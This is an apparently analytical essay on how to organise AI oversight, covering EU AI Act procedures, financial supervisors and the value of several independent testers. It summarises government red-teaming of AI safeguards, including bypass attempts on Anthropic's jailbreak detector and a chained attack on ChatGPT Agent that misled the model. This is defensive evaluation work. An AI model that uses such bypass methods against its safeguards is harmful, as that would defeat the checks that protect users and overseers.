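Slowness and inflexibility count against a single main overseer. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. An AI institution that took that long to set up would begin work on models very different from those its founders had in mind. Once established, it might also be hard to change, as reformers of the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. It could then miss new risks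 because it was still running old tests.

Treaties seldom have both many members and strict obligations. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. This trade-off is mostly a problem for rule-making, but an international overseer could face it over access. The countries where developers are based might refuse to join if the overseer insisted on examining the inside of every frontier model, but it would learn little from published reports alone.

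Forum shopping, or choosing the body most likely to give you what you want, can help or harm. Rich countries used it to get strong international rules on intellectual property. They resisted discussing them at a UN trade body where developing countries were pressing their case, pushed the issue to a specialised agency, and then took it to the World Trade Organization. Campaigners against landmines also used it, leaving a slow UN process for new talks that produced a ban. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful examples, though weaker parties sometimes succeed.

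Forum shopping affects what AI overseers can find out. An institute that a developer avoids, perhaps because it publishes its findings, cannot test the model before release. Cihon and colleagues saw an early sign of selective participation in 2020, when leading AI firms sat on an expert group of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. However, whistleblowers and campaign groups can also take their evidence to another overseer if the first ignores it.

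How centralization affects policy coordination also depends on design. A single institution can keep its rules from contradicting one another, but separate institutions sometimes do this without a central authority. Many regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, after decades of inaction and forum shopping. Consistent rules alone would not give overseers more information about a model, though common definitions would make reports easier to compare.

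*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? Design Lessons from History* concludes that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but that a badly designed one that governments could not get rid of might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The paper recommends monitoring the existing bodies until it becomes clear which is more likely, checking whether their rules conflict, whether they cooperate, and whether anyone fills the gaps.

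### One overseer per country or one for the world

Most of the objections Cihon and colleagues list are weaker when the single overseer covers only one country. A national parliament can create the overseer without the agreement of 125 governments, and can require every developer in its territory to cooperate, so it does not have to relax its demands to attract members. Developers also cannot choose among agencies at home, though they can still choose among countries, at least for tests they are free to refuse.

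A single global overseer faces much greater difficulties. When Canada and France proposed a modest international panel on AI in 2018, the United States vetoed it at the G7, and negotiations moved to the OECD. Most leading developers are American, so a global overseer might be unable to obtain their models without US support. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would add complexity without removing the obstacle.

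The case for one main overseer is therefore strongest within a country, or within a union such as the EU that can pass binding laws. The US and the UK could each have one main overseer and still get a second opinion by testing the same model separately and comparing results. But a country without a leading developer would find it harder to insist on access to models its citizens use.

### Capture, lack of money and error

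CAISI shows how quickly a small institute can lose its independence. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter in which he raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By October, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and so used an argument for concentrating oversight to justify closer political control.

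In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that the centre still had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days, and his successor a few months. Officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to two former government officials. Critics feared findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

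If CAISI had been the only body testing these models, outsiders would have had no government findings once it stopped publishing. But UK AISI had published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Defenders of a main overseer can answer some of these objections with better design. Legislation could give the body a permanent legal basis, protect its director from dismissal and require it to publish. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Stein and colleagues propose funding public evaluators through a mix of taxes and industry fees, which would make it harder for one government to cut their funding. The fees would have to be compulsory, or companies could threaten to withhold them. The Institute for Progress proposes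 a foundation through which industry and charities could support projects, but donors might then influence which projects go ahead.

Staff can have financial interests too. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and its value could soon reach $900 billion, according to The New York Times. Requiring all staff to sell such stakes would protect the overseer's independence but make recruitment even harder.

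For institutions that cannot adapt, Cihon and colleagues suggest regularly renegotiating their mandates and using sunset clauses, under which a body or rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. They also mention starting with a narrow set of tasks and adding others in modules, and writing rules as general principles that do not depend on today's technology. They think such measures have often worked in the past, partly because the institutions were decentralised.

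Honest mistakes are harder to protect against. An independent, well-funded overseer may still choose the wrong test and conclude that a dangerous model is safe. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office, and Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies draw on a pool of outside auditors. But outsiders who only read the overseer's reports are unlikely to notice what its tests missed. If a single overseer lets outsiders test the model too, it has accepted the need for several testers, though it still decides what to do when they disagree.

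## The case for one technical centre that informs national and sectoral regulators

Overseers may be able to collect some information through one body and the rest through many. Under a third proposal, one technical centre collects model-level information, while the regulators of banks, hospitals and employers go on collecting use-level information. The law requires each side to supply what the other lacks. This would spare bank supervisors from testing models and the centre from reading bank customers' complaints.

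Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares the most powerful models to a jet engine that could go into many different machines, and an AI system for a risky use, such as credit scoring, to a supersonic aircraft. Engineers can test an engine once for all the airlines that will use it, but someone else has to check whether each airline services its aircraft properly. The comparison is imperfect because an engine works in much the same way in any aircraft, whereas a model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, data and software tools that a company gives it. For example, the centre may find that a model refuses to reveal private information, but a hospital may then connect the model to its patient records in a way that invalidates the finding.

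There is also an economic argument for overseeing models centrally. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* predicts that much of Britain's advantage in AI will come from specialised development and specific applications. It adds that if the law put the burden on the large foreign developers, smaller British companies could use those developers' models without worrying about safety risks. This is too optimistic, because some problems, like the hospital's, arise only where a model is used. But small companies would at least be spared tests that few people know how to run.

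The centre need not be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an independent technical body without regulatory duties, on the grounds that regulating would threaten its status as a trusted tester. Such a centre may get franker answers, but it can pass on only what developers have agreed to release. The EU instead gave its AI Office powers to compel developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Act also sets out the channels between the AI Office and national authorities, with deadlines, so it shows in some detail how the third proposal would work.

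### Which tasks belong at the centre

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of AI governance countries should handle together, given that international cooperation is complex and costly. It assesses nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

One country's AI industry can affect other countries. For example, a model from California might help a criminal in one country attack a hospital in another. Companies can also move their work to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage), so a country that acts alone may lose its developers without making anybody safer. Few countries have people who can test a frontier model, but the rest could use those countries' results. Finally, if different countries' rules and technical systems worked together, a developer might be able to send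 the same safety report to several governments.

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from cooperation in five areas: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that provide computing power, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and whether AI made it). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, bias mitigation, the distribution of chips, and data provenance (the origin of the data used in AI). *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes that took part, recommends governing these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

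These results fit the third proposal fairly well. Testing a model takes rare skills, and a result from one country is usually just as informative in another. Bias depends more on local facts, such as which groups live in a country and what its courts count as discrimination. But the two divisions don't match exactly. The origin of a model's training data is model-level information but belongs to the weaker group. Incident monitoring belongs to the stronger group, although people notice many incidents where they use the models. A centre would therefore depend on local regulators to learn about many incidents.

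The framework also doesn't specify what form cooperation should take. Countries could get many of the benefits by agreeing on a common test or a common report form, while still running their own tests.

### When a national authority lacks facts about the model

Suppose a Spanish company sells software that ranks job applicants using an American developer's model. The AI Act treats hiring software as "high-risk", a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Older applicants complain that the software marks them down, and the Spanish market surveillance authority opens an investigation. The company hands over its test results and the instructions it gave the model, but it does not know whether the developer had already noticed this bias or had changed the model in the month the complaints began.

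If the authority cannot finish its investigation without these facts, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance*, which reproduces the current text. The AI Office must then supply any relevant information without delay and within 30 days.

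The AI Office may already have the developer's documents, so that an official only has to find the right pages. If it doesn't, the Commission can demand them from the developer under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a demand must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and ask for access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Doing all of this in 30 days would be very difficult, and Article 75(3) does not allow more time when the AI Office starts with nothing.

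The AI Office also decides which information is relevant. It does not have to give the Spanish authority anything beyond the facts that help establish whether the hiring software breaks the rules. If its file also shows that the model is good at writing malicious code, Article 75(3) does not require the Office to mention it. This limit protects trade secrets, but the officials choosing the documents will know less about the complaints than the Spanish investigators do. Suppose the developer had changed how the model reads dates on a CV. An official in Brussels could easily overlook that change in a training record, while an investigator with forty complaints from older applicants would recognise its importance at once. The authority can reduce this risk by writing a detailed request, but it can only ask about problems it already suspects.

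Article 78 requires the Spanish authority to keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. Developers have more reason to cooperate if they can count on these protections. But an authority that has deleted a file cannot consult it if someone later complains about another product that runs on the same model.

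The AI Act contains a more cooperative arrangement for general-purpose systems, such as an assistant that an employer could use directly to sort applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules for high-risk uses, they must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the other national authorities. Joint work makes the choice of documents less of a problem, because people who know the complaints and people who know the model can look at the same evidence.

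Other public bodies are a step further away from the developer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies how bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents under the Act. A Spanish equality body, for instance, would send its request to the market surveillance authority, which should answer without undue delay. The equality body would also keep any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. Without such a power, it might depend on information from the developer that officials in Brussels, and then in Madrid, had decided to pass on.

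National authorities had little occasion to use Article 75(3) in 2026 because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Spanish authority therefore could not yet have found the hiring software in breach of them. The European Parliament and Council say the delay was partly because technical standards arrived late and some national authorities were set up late.

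### Warnings from the scientific panel

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also warn the centre by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the class of models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

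Suppose a panel member in Vienna finds that a released model can attack hospital networks with almost no human help. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may prepare an alert on their own initiative. If at least three of them ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, and a majority of members must support it, which means 31 votes when the panel is full.

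The AI Office must deal with the alert within two weeks. It can ask for more information, in which case the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. It then either closes the alert or uses the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model, or request changes from the developer. It must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before taking any of these measures. Neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation requires it to tell the Board when it closes an alert.

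If the panel wants the developer's own documents before it votes, it must ask for them through the Commission. The rapporteur, who leads the task, needs the authorisation of at least a third of the panel and must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and the Commission sends it to the developer. Only the rapporteur and the other members appointed to the task, normally two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time. With three readers, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would come from people who had not seen the documents.

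These rules make leaks less likely and protect developers from investigations based on one person's mistaken suspicion, but they also make it harder for a specialist to get a warning through. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact among the members' backgrounds. The expert in Vienna would therefore need the votes of many people who could not check her experiment themselves. The implementing regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so an expert who spends a month preparing an alert on her own initiative would apparently be unpaid.

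Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This makes their warnings more credible, but few are likely to know how the newest models work from the inside. They will probably contribute mainly by testing released models and spotting what the AI Office has misunderstood, which helps only after the public has access.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the panel starting in August 2025, a year before its full investigative powers began. But experts could still apply to join the panel until mid-September 2025, and the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, so for the first ten months nobody could issue an alert. No alert appears to have become public since. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers at the end of August 2026, so it can start asking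 questions without waiting for the panel.

National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. If the Spanish authority received a developer's evaluation and couldn't tell whether the test was any good, it could ask for experts to interpret it. The AI Office would have two weeks to decide, taking into account the panel's workload and whether other countries needed its help. If the Office agreed, the Commission would appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. A small country could therefore get expert advice without hiring its own model testers.

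### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

Before the Omnibus, the Commission already had a role in supervising AI systems whose supplier had developed the underlying model. The Omnibus makes that role exclusive and extends it to systems supplied by another company in the developer's group, so a developer can no longer avoid the AI Office by having a sister company sell its chatbot. It also gives the AI Office sole authority over AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines. These changes applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

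For the developers' own products, the AI Office therefore receives both kinds of information. Suppliers of high-risk systems under its supervision must report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly inform the authority of the country where the supplier or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Ireland and the harm occurs in Portugal, under this provision the AI Office must inform the Irish authority but need not inform the Portuguese one. That may be efficient for legal proceedings, but Portuguese officials are better placed to visit the school or workplace where it happened.

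A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and explain its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. After that, it must periodically update the authority on major developments, without disclosing anything confidential. Four months is a long wait when a problem is still affecting people, and the developer of a frontier model may have replaced it by then.

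The law gives the AI Office strong powers to investigate the systems it supervises. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff. However, it may enter only premises within the Union, and the developers with the most advanced models do much of their work in the United States. For these developers, the power to order access and explanations probably matters more than the power to enter premises.

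National or sectoral authorities still oversee several uses of AI even when the same company made the model and the system. These include AI connected with products such as medical devices, systems that manage critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Omnibus also moved machinery towards a sectoral approach, under which the Commission will add AI requirements to existing machine safety law. The Omnibus therefore gave the centre more work where the developer controls the product, and left or returned work to specialists where knowledge of the setting matters more. This is close to the third proposal, though the AI Office's role in chatbots and online platforms goes beyond it.

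Sharing information remains harder than collecting it. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and, if their employers agree, experts from national authorities to help it monitor companies. It must share what this monitoring reveals with the relevant national authorities, but it may use information collected under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council also state that when the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms both apply, officials may use information collected under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company could therefore prevent one Commission team from using another's evidence, even if both were investigating the same chatbot on the same platform.

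The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff to do its work in a reasonable time. It leaves the amounts to the normal budget process.

### What financial supervisors can find out

Banking is a good test of the sectoral half of the proposal because bank supervisors are experienced, well funded and used to demanding information. Under the AI Act, the financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, that banks provide or use in direct connection with financial services. It can therefore use Article 75(3) if a bank's scoring system runs on a model that the bank cannot explain.

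The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial supervisors other powers over technology suppliers. It requires financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must give the company and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A supervisor can therefore find out which of its banks depend on the same AI service, something the AI Office would have trouble learning from the developer's technical files.

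DORA also reaches some suppliers directly. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. One of them becomes its lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A supplier that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but as a last resort national supervisors can require banks to suspend the service. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank uses a frontier model through a cloud company, the cloud company may therefore be under direct oversight while the model's developer is not.

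Britain has a similar critical third parties regime. The Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for those services, demand information and investigate. Designated suppliers must also assess their own compliance and report serious incidents. An AI developer has none of these duties unless the Treasury designates it, although a bank's supervisor can still ask the bank what it knows about the developer.

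Both regimes mainly address the danger that banks will be unable to operate because a supplier fails or is attacked. But Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, raised the concern that an attacker with such a model could endanger a bank even if the bank had never bought anything from Anthropic. DORA's contract rights are of little help when the bank has no contract with the company. Article 75(3) doesn't cover this case either, because it requires an investigation of a particular high-risk system, whereas the supervisor wants to know what the model could do to the bank's software.

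The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve showed that they took the risk seriously when they called in the heads of banks, but this doesn't show that they had tested the model or seen confidential results. A bank supervisor's usual powers would not have entitled it to be among the users Anthropic selected. At most, it could have questioned banks that had access, and they would have known what the model found in their own systems, not what it could do elsewhere.

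The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and a small supervisor in another country could also all read UK AISI's published results on Mythos at the same time, without a legal request. Publication took six days, much less than the 30 that Article 75(3) allows. But a published report must leave out details that would help an attacker. A supervisor deciding which banking software to repair first would need some of those details, and somebody able to explain them.

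A technical centre could serve financial supervisors better if it could exchange information with them without needing an investigation. Before a model's release, the centre might tell them in confidence which kinds of banking software the model can break into and how much skill an attacker would need. The supervisors could reply with facts the centre lacks, such as how many banks use that software and how long they take to install a security update. Either the developer or the law would have to permit this exchange. Otherwise, the centre may hold the most important facts about the risk but be unable to share them with the people who would have to respond.

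### Delay and shared errors

Critics can object that the centre becomes a bottleneck. Under the AI Act, the AI Office decides which model-level facts a national authority receives, whether the scientific panel helps that authority, whether the panel gets a developer's documents, and whether an alert leads to an investigation. If each of the EU's 27 countries sent one request a month, the AI Office's small safety unit might have to answer all 27 while running its own tests.

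More staff would shorten the queue of requests, as would sharing routine information before anyone asks. The AI Office could keep a confidential file on each leading model, listing its versions, known weaknesses and test results, and let national authorities consult it. They would then need to make requests under Article 75(3) only for unusual questions. But a thief could get the file by attacking any of the 27 authorities, including the least protected. Descriptions of how to defeat a model's safeguards would probably have to stay with the AI Office.

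Regulators that rely on one technical centre also share its errors, which are harder to deal with than queues. If the AI Office wrongly concludes that a model is incapable of operating industrial equipment unsupervised, the regulators of power stations, ports and factories may all approve products on that basis. They are also less likely to doubt the finding because it comes from an official source.

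Supporters can answer that most of these regulators would not have tested the model at all. A port authority without model testers would have relied on the developer's claims, which also produce shared errors when every regulator reads the same document. A centre that discovers its mistake can correct it everywhere on the same day if it has recorded who received the original finding. This answer is convincing for small authorities, but weaker for countries or sectors that could afford their own competent testers but stop paying for them because the centre exists.

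The centre can make its errors easier to find by sending regulators the evidence behind its conclusions. A failed test means little unless they know which version of the model the centre tested, which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and whether its safeguards were on. A ports regulator might see from these details that the test used none of the software that ports use. Article 75(3) does not say whether the AI Office must include such details, since it refers only to information that the Office considers relevant.

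Evidence from use can also correct the centre's findings. If three factories report that a model has operated machines in ways the AI Office thought impossible, the Office has good reason to repeat its test. This works only if somebody connects the three reports and sends them to the Office, and if the first incidents do little enough harm to learn from. For a rare and catastrophic ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, waiting for evidence from use would be reckless.

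The scientific panel is supposed to provide an earlier check. Its members are independent of the developers but less so of the AI Office, which runs their secretariat with the Commission's research centre, controls their access to confidential documents and can close their alerts. Panel members can still test released models with ordinary accounts. To check a finding about an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, they would need the same access as the AI Office, which they can get only if the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

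## Whether a second tester finds what the first one missed

Much of the case for distributed oversight depends on testers catching one another's mistakes. A made-up example shows how much their success at this varies with how many testers there are, how differently they work and how hard each one tries.

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, and a tester finds each with probability 0.6. If a second tester works independently and is equally skilled, the faults the first one missed are no harder for the second to find than any others. On average, the second tester finds 24 of the 40 faults the first one missed, and together they find 84. A third such tester brings the total to about 94. In general, n independent testers who each find a fault with probability p together find an average share of 1 − (1 − p)^n of the faults.

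The political scientist Martin Landau made a well-known case for this kind of redundancy in government in 1969. After a flight on a plane with a damaged rudder, the pilot told him that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to their high redundancy, and thought organisations needed spare parts too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

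### Testers who miss the same faults

A second tester adds less when it uses the same methods as the first, because both miss the faults those methods can't detect. Suppose a system has 100 faults, 25 of which the testers' shared methods can't detect, and each tester independently finds 80% of the other 75. On average, the first tester finds 60 faults and the second adds 12. If each tester instead had an independent 60% chance of finding each of the 100 faults, the first would still find 60, but the second would add 24.

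| Number of testers | Faults found if testers are independent | Faults found if 25 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 72 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 99.99 | Just under 75 |

An outsider who saw only the first tester's results could not tell which column applied.

A much weaker second tester might find only 40% of faults but use a completely different method. It would have the same 40% chance of finding each fault, including those the first tester cannot see, so it would find 16 of the 40 faults the first one missed, for a total of 76. That is more than any number of strong testers could find if they all shared the same blind spot.

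### Testers who rely on each other

Each tester may also try less hard because the other exists. If two independent testers each find only half of the 100 faults, they still find 75 between them. But if each finds fewer than about 37, together they find fewer than the 60 that one tester would find with full effort. In the example where 25 faults are invisible to both, that threshold rises to about 41.

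Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier work on whether duplicate agencies are wasteful took the agencies' behaviour as given, and so left out collective action problems, such as each agency leaving the work to another. In his mathematical model, agencies choose how much effort to put in, and their goals may differ from those of the politician who decides how many agencies to use.

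Relaxing is one of several ways redundancy can backfire. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might reduce security. His reasons were common-mode error (one failure defeats several guards at once), social shirking (guards leave the work to one another) and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel better protected). An AI developer might overcompensate by releasing a riskier model because two institutes had examined it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that redundancy could backfire in these ways, but not how often it does.

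Testers also have to communicate. If each of n bodies deals directly with all the others, they need n(n−1)/2 links, such as secrecy agreements and secure ways to send files. Ten bodies need 45 links, but only nine if one acts as a hub. Many pairs would have little to discuss, so 45 is an upper limit. Still, adding a third tester raises the number of links from one to three, while in the example with a shared blind spot that tester finds only two or three more faults.

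### Two institutes test the same models

In late 2024, the American institute (then called US AISI, now CAISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The models are long out of date, but the institutes published enough detail for outsiders to compare their results. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that each ran its own tests while they worked together on methods and interpretation. Both had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

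The table combines results from that report, from a shorter summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and from the report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The hacking percentages are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| What they tested | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, hacking | 32.5% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% | 36% of 14 tasks at "apprentice" level; best comparison model 29% |
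| Claude, software and AI development | 57% of the best human improvement to AI models; best comparison model 48% | 66% of software tasks; best comparison model 64% |
| Claude, safeguards | Publicly known attacks succeeded in most cases | Public and private attacks succeeded routinely |
| o1, hacking | 45% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% | 79% of tasks at "technical non-expert" level; best comparison model 90% |
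| Both models, biology | Published | Not published |

The institutes agreed about Claude's safeguards, and both found it better than the comparison models at software development. Their apparent disagreement about whether it was better at hacking is based on a difference of one task in each set of tests. Claude solved one fewer of the American challenges than the best comparison model (13 against 14) and one more of the harder British tasks (five against four). NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

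An institute's new results could differ from its earlier ones by as much as the two institutes' results differed from each other. In the o1 report, US AISI scored the same version of Claude at 35% on the same challenges, up from 32.5% the month before. UK AISI's figure for Claude at apprentice level rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. So not every difference between the institutes is a mistake that one caught in the other's work.

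The results for o1 differ more. In the American tests, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, and three more, all in cryptography. Of the British tasks on finding or exploiting software flaws, it solved none that every other model had failed, and UK AISI concluded that it performed within the margin of error of the best existing models. (For apprentice-level tasks, the report's summary gives o1 46%, but its main text gives 36%.) An official who read only the American results would have thought that o1 was better at hacking than any other available model, but the British results showed no such advance.

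Both institutes could have been right, because they used different tasks. The British suite included 32 private tasks, which were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, while the American suite was entirely public. Using different tasks let the institutes together learn about a wider range of abilities, but it gave them little chance to catch errors in each other's measurements.

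The two institutes also shared some limitations. Both tested the models as agents, which use tools to work towards a goal in a series of steps. Their agents had the same simple design, in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result before proposing the next action. The early version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes adapted their agents to this, but they acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. If the remaining trouble hid a dangerous ability, a second institute testing the same version with a similar agent could easily have missed it too.

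Overseers can sometimes get a second opinion by having someone read the records of a test rather than run a new one. Specialists from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency read records of o1's attempts and commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were. UK AISI's staff reviewed their own records of the Claude test and noticed that the model had sometimes found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so they counted those answers as correct. Another institute reading the same records could catch mistakes of this kind with much less work than testing the model again, although it could not discover an ability that the model never showed during the test.

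### What the institutes found in safeguards

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of longer collaborations with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested several versions of the same defence, a system that detects attempts to bypass the safeguards of models such as Claude Opus 4. The testers received prototypes, models with different levels of protection (including none), internal documents and live scores from the detection system. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and one discovery led Anthropic to redesign the defence.

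This comes close to the case in the calculation, because two testers examined the same thing. However, Anthropic attributes the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what. A second institute would have added little if both found most of the weaknesses, but a great deal if each found a different half.

Anthropic also gave the testers a list of weaknesses it already knew about, so they could concentrate on promising areas. This probably made each tester more effective. But if both institutes start from the same list, they may search the same areas and neglect the rest. A developer could reduce this risk by having one institute work for a few weeks before it sees the list.

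OpenAI gave the institutes different jobs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and found two new flaws. CAISI at first thought an attacker could not exploit them, but its team combined them with a way of misleading the model and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

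UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes, models without some of their safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off certain protections during testing. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses would have been much harder for a real attacker to find without such access.

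Dividing the work covered more ground and avoided duplication, but it left only one government institute responsible for each subject. If UK AISI missed a weakness in the biological safeguards, CAISI's work on the product's security was unlikely to reveal it. Even if neither institute became less careful, someone who knew that two were involved could overestimate how many times a given safeguard was checked.

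These accounts are better evidence that governments find faults developers have missed than that a second institute finds faults the first has missed. They also come from companies with an interest in presenting the collaborations as successful. OpenAI mentions that other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, but doesn't say whether they found any of the same weaknesses as UK AISI. According to NIST (2025), CAISI completed its work with both developers "in partnership with" UK AISI. This partnership may have improved the tests, but it makes the institutes less like the independent testers in the calculation.

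### Running the same tests in several countries

Members of the international network of testing institutes have come closer to repeating one another's tests. In their first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. NIST says they wanted to learn how to test jointly, not to discover anything new about the model, so they did not mind that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for it. They learned that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) then looked at whether results change with the language of a test and how AI models compare with people at judging other models' answers.

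The network published the results of its third exercise, on agents, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Office, UK AISI and Australia's institute tested the hacking abilities of two unnamed models. They first agreed on common settings for two benchmarks, then each varied different settings to see whether the results changed. Institutes from several countries analysed the records. This design made the results comparable without requiring each institute to repeat all the work.

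The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a single attempt can mislead. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. If two institutes had each tried every task once, luck alone would have let the second find many abilities that the first had missed, but the first could have found most of them by trying again. In this exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A second tester is worth the extra coordination mainly for faults that the first would not find by repeating its own test.

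Changing the test can reveal more than repeating it. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest rates of safe behaviour reached about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversational tasks. In the third exercise, which tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, the highest rates were around 60–70%, and only for a few combinations of model and risk. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and topics, but it suggests that several institutes could all have overestimated the models' safety if they had tested only conversations.

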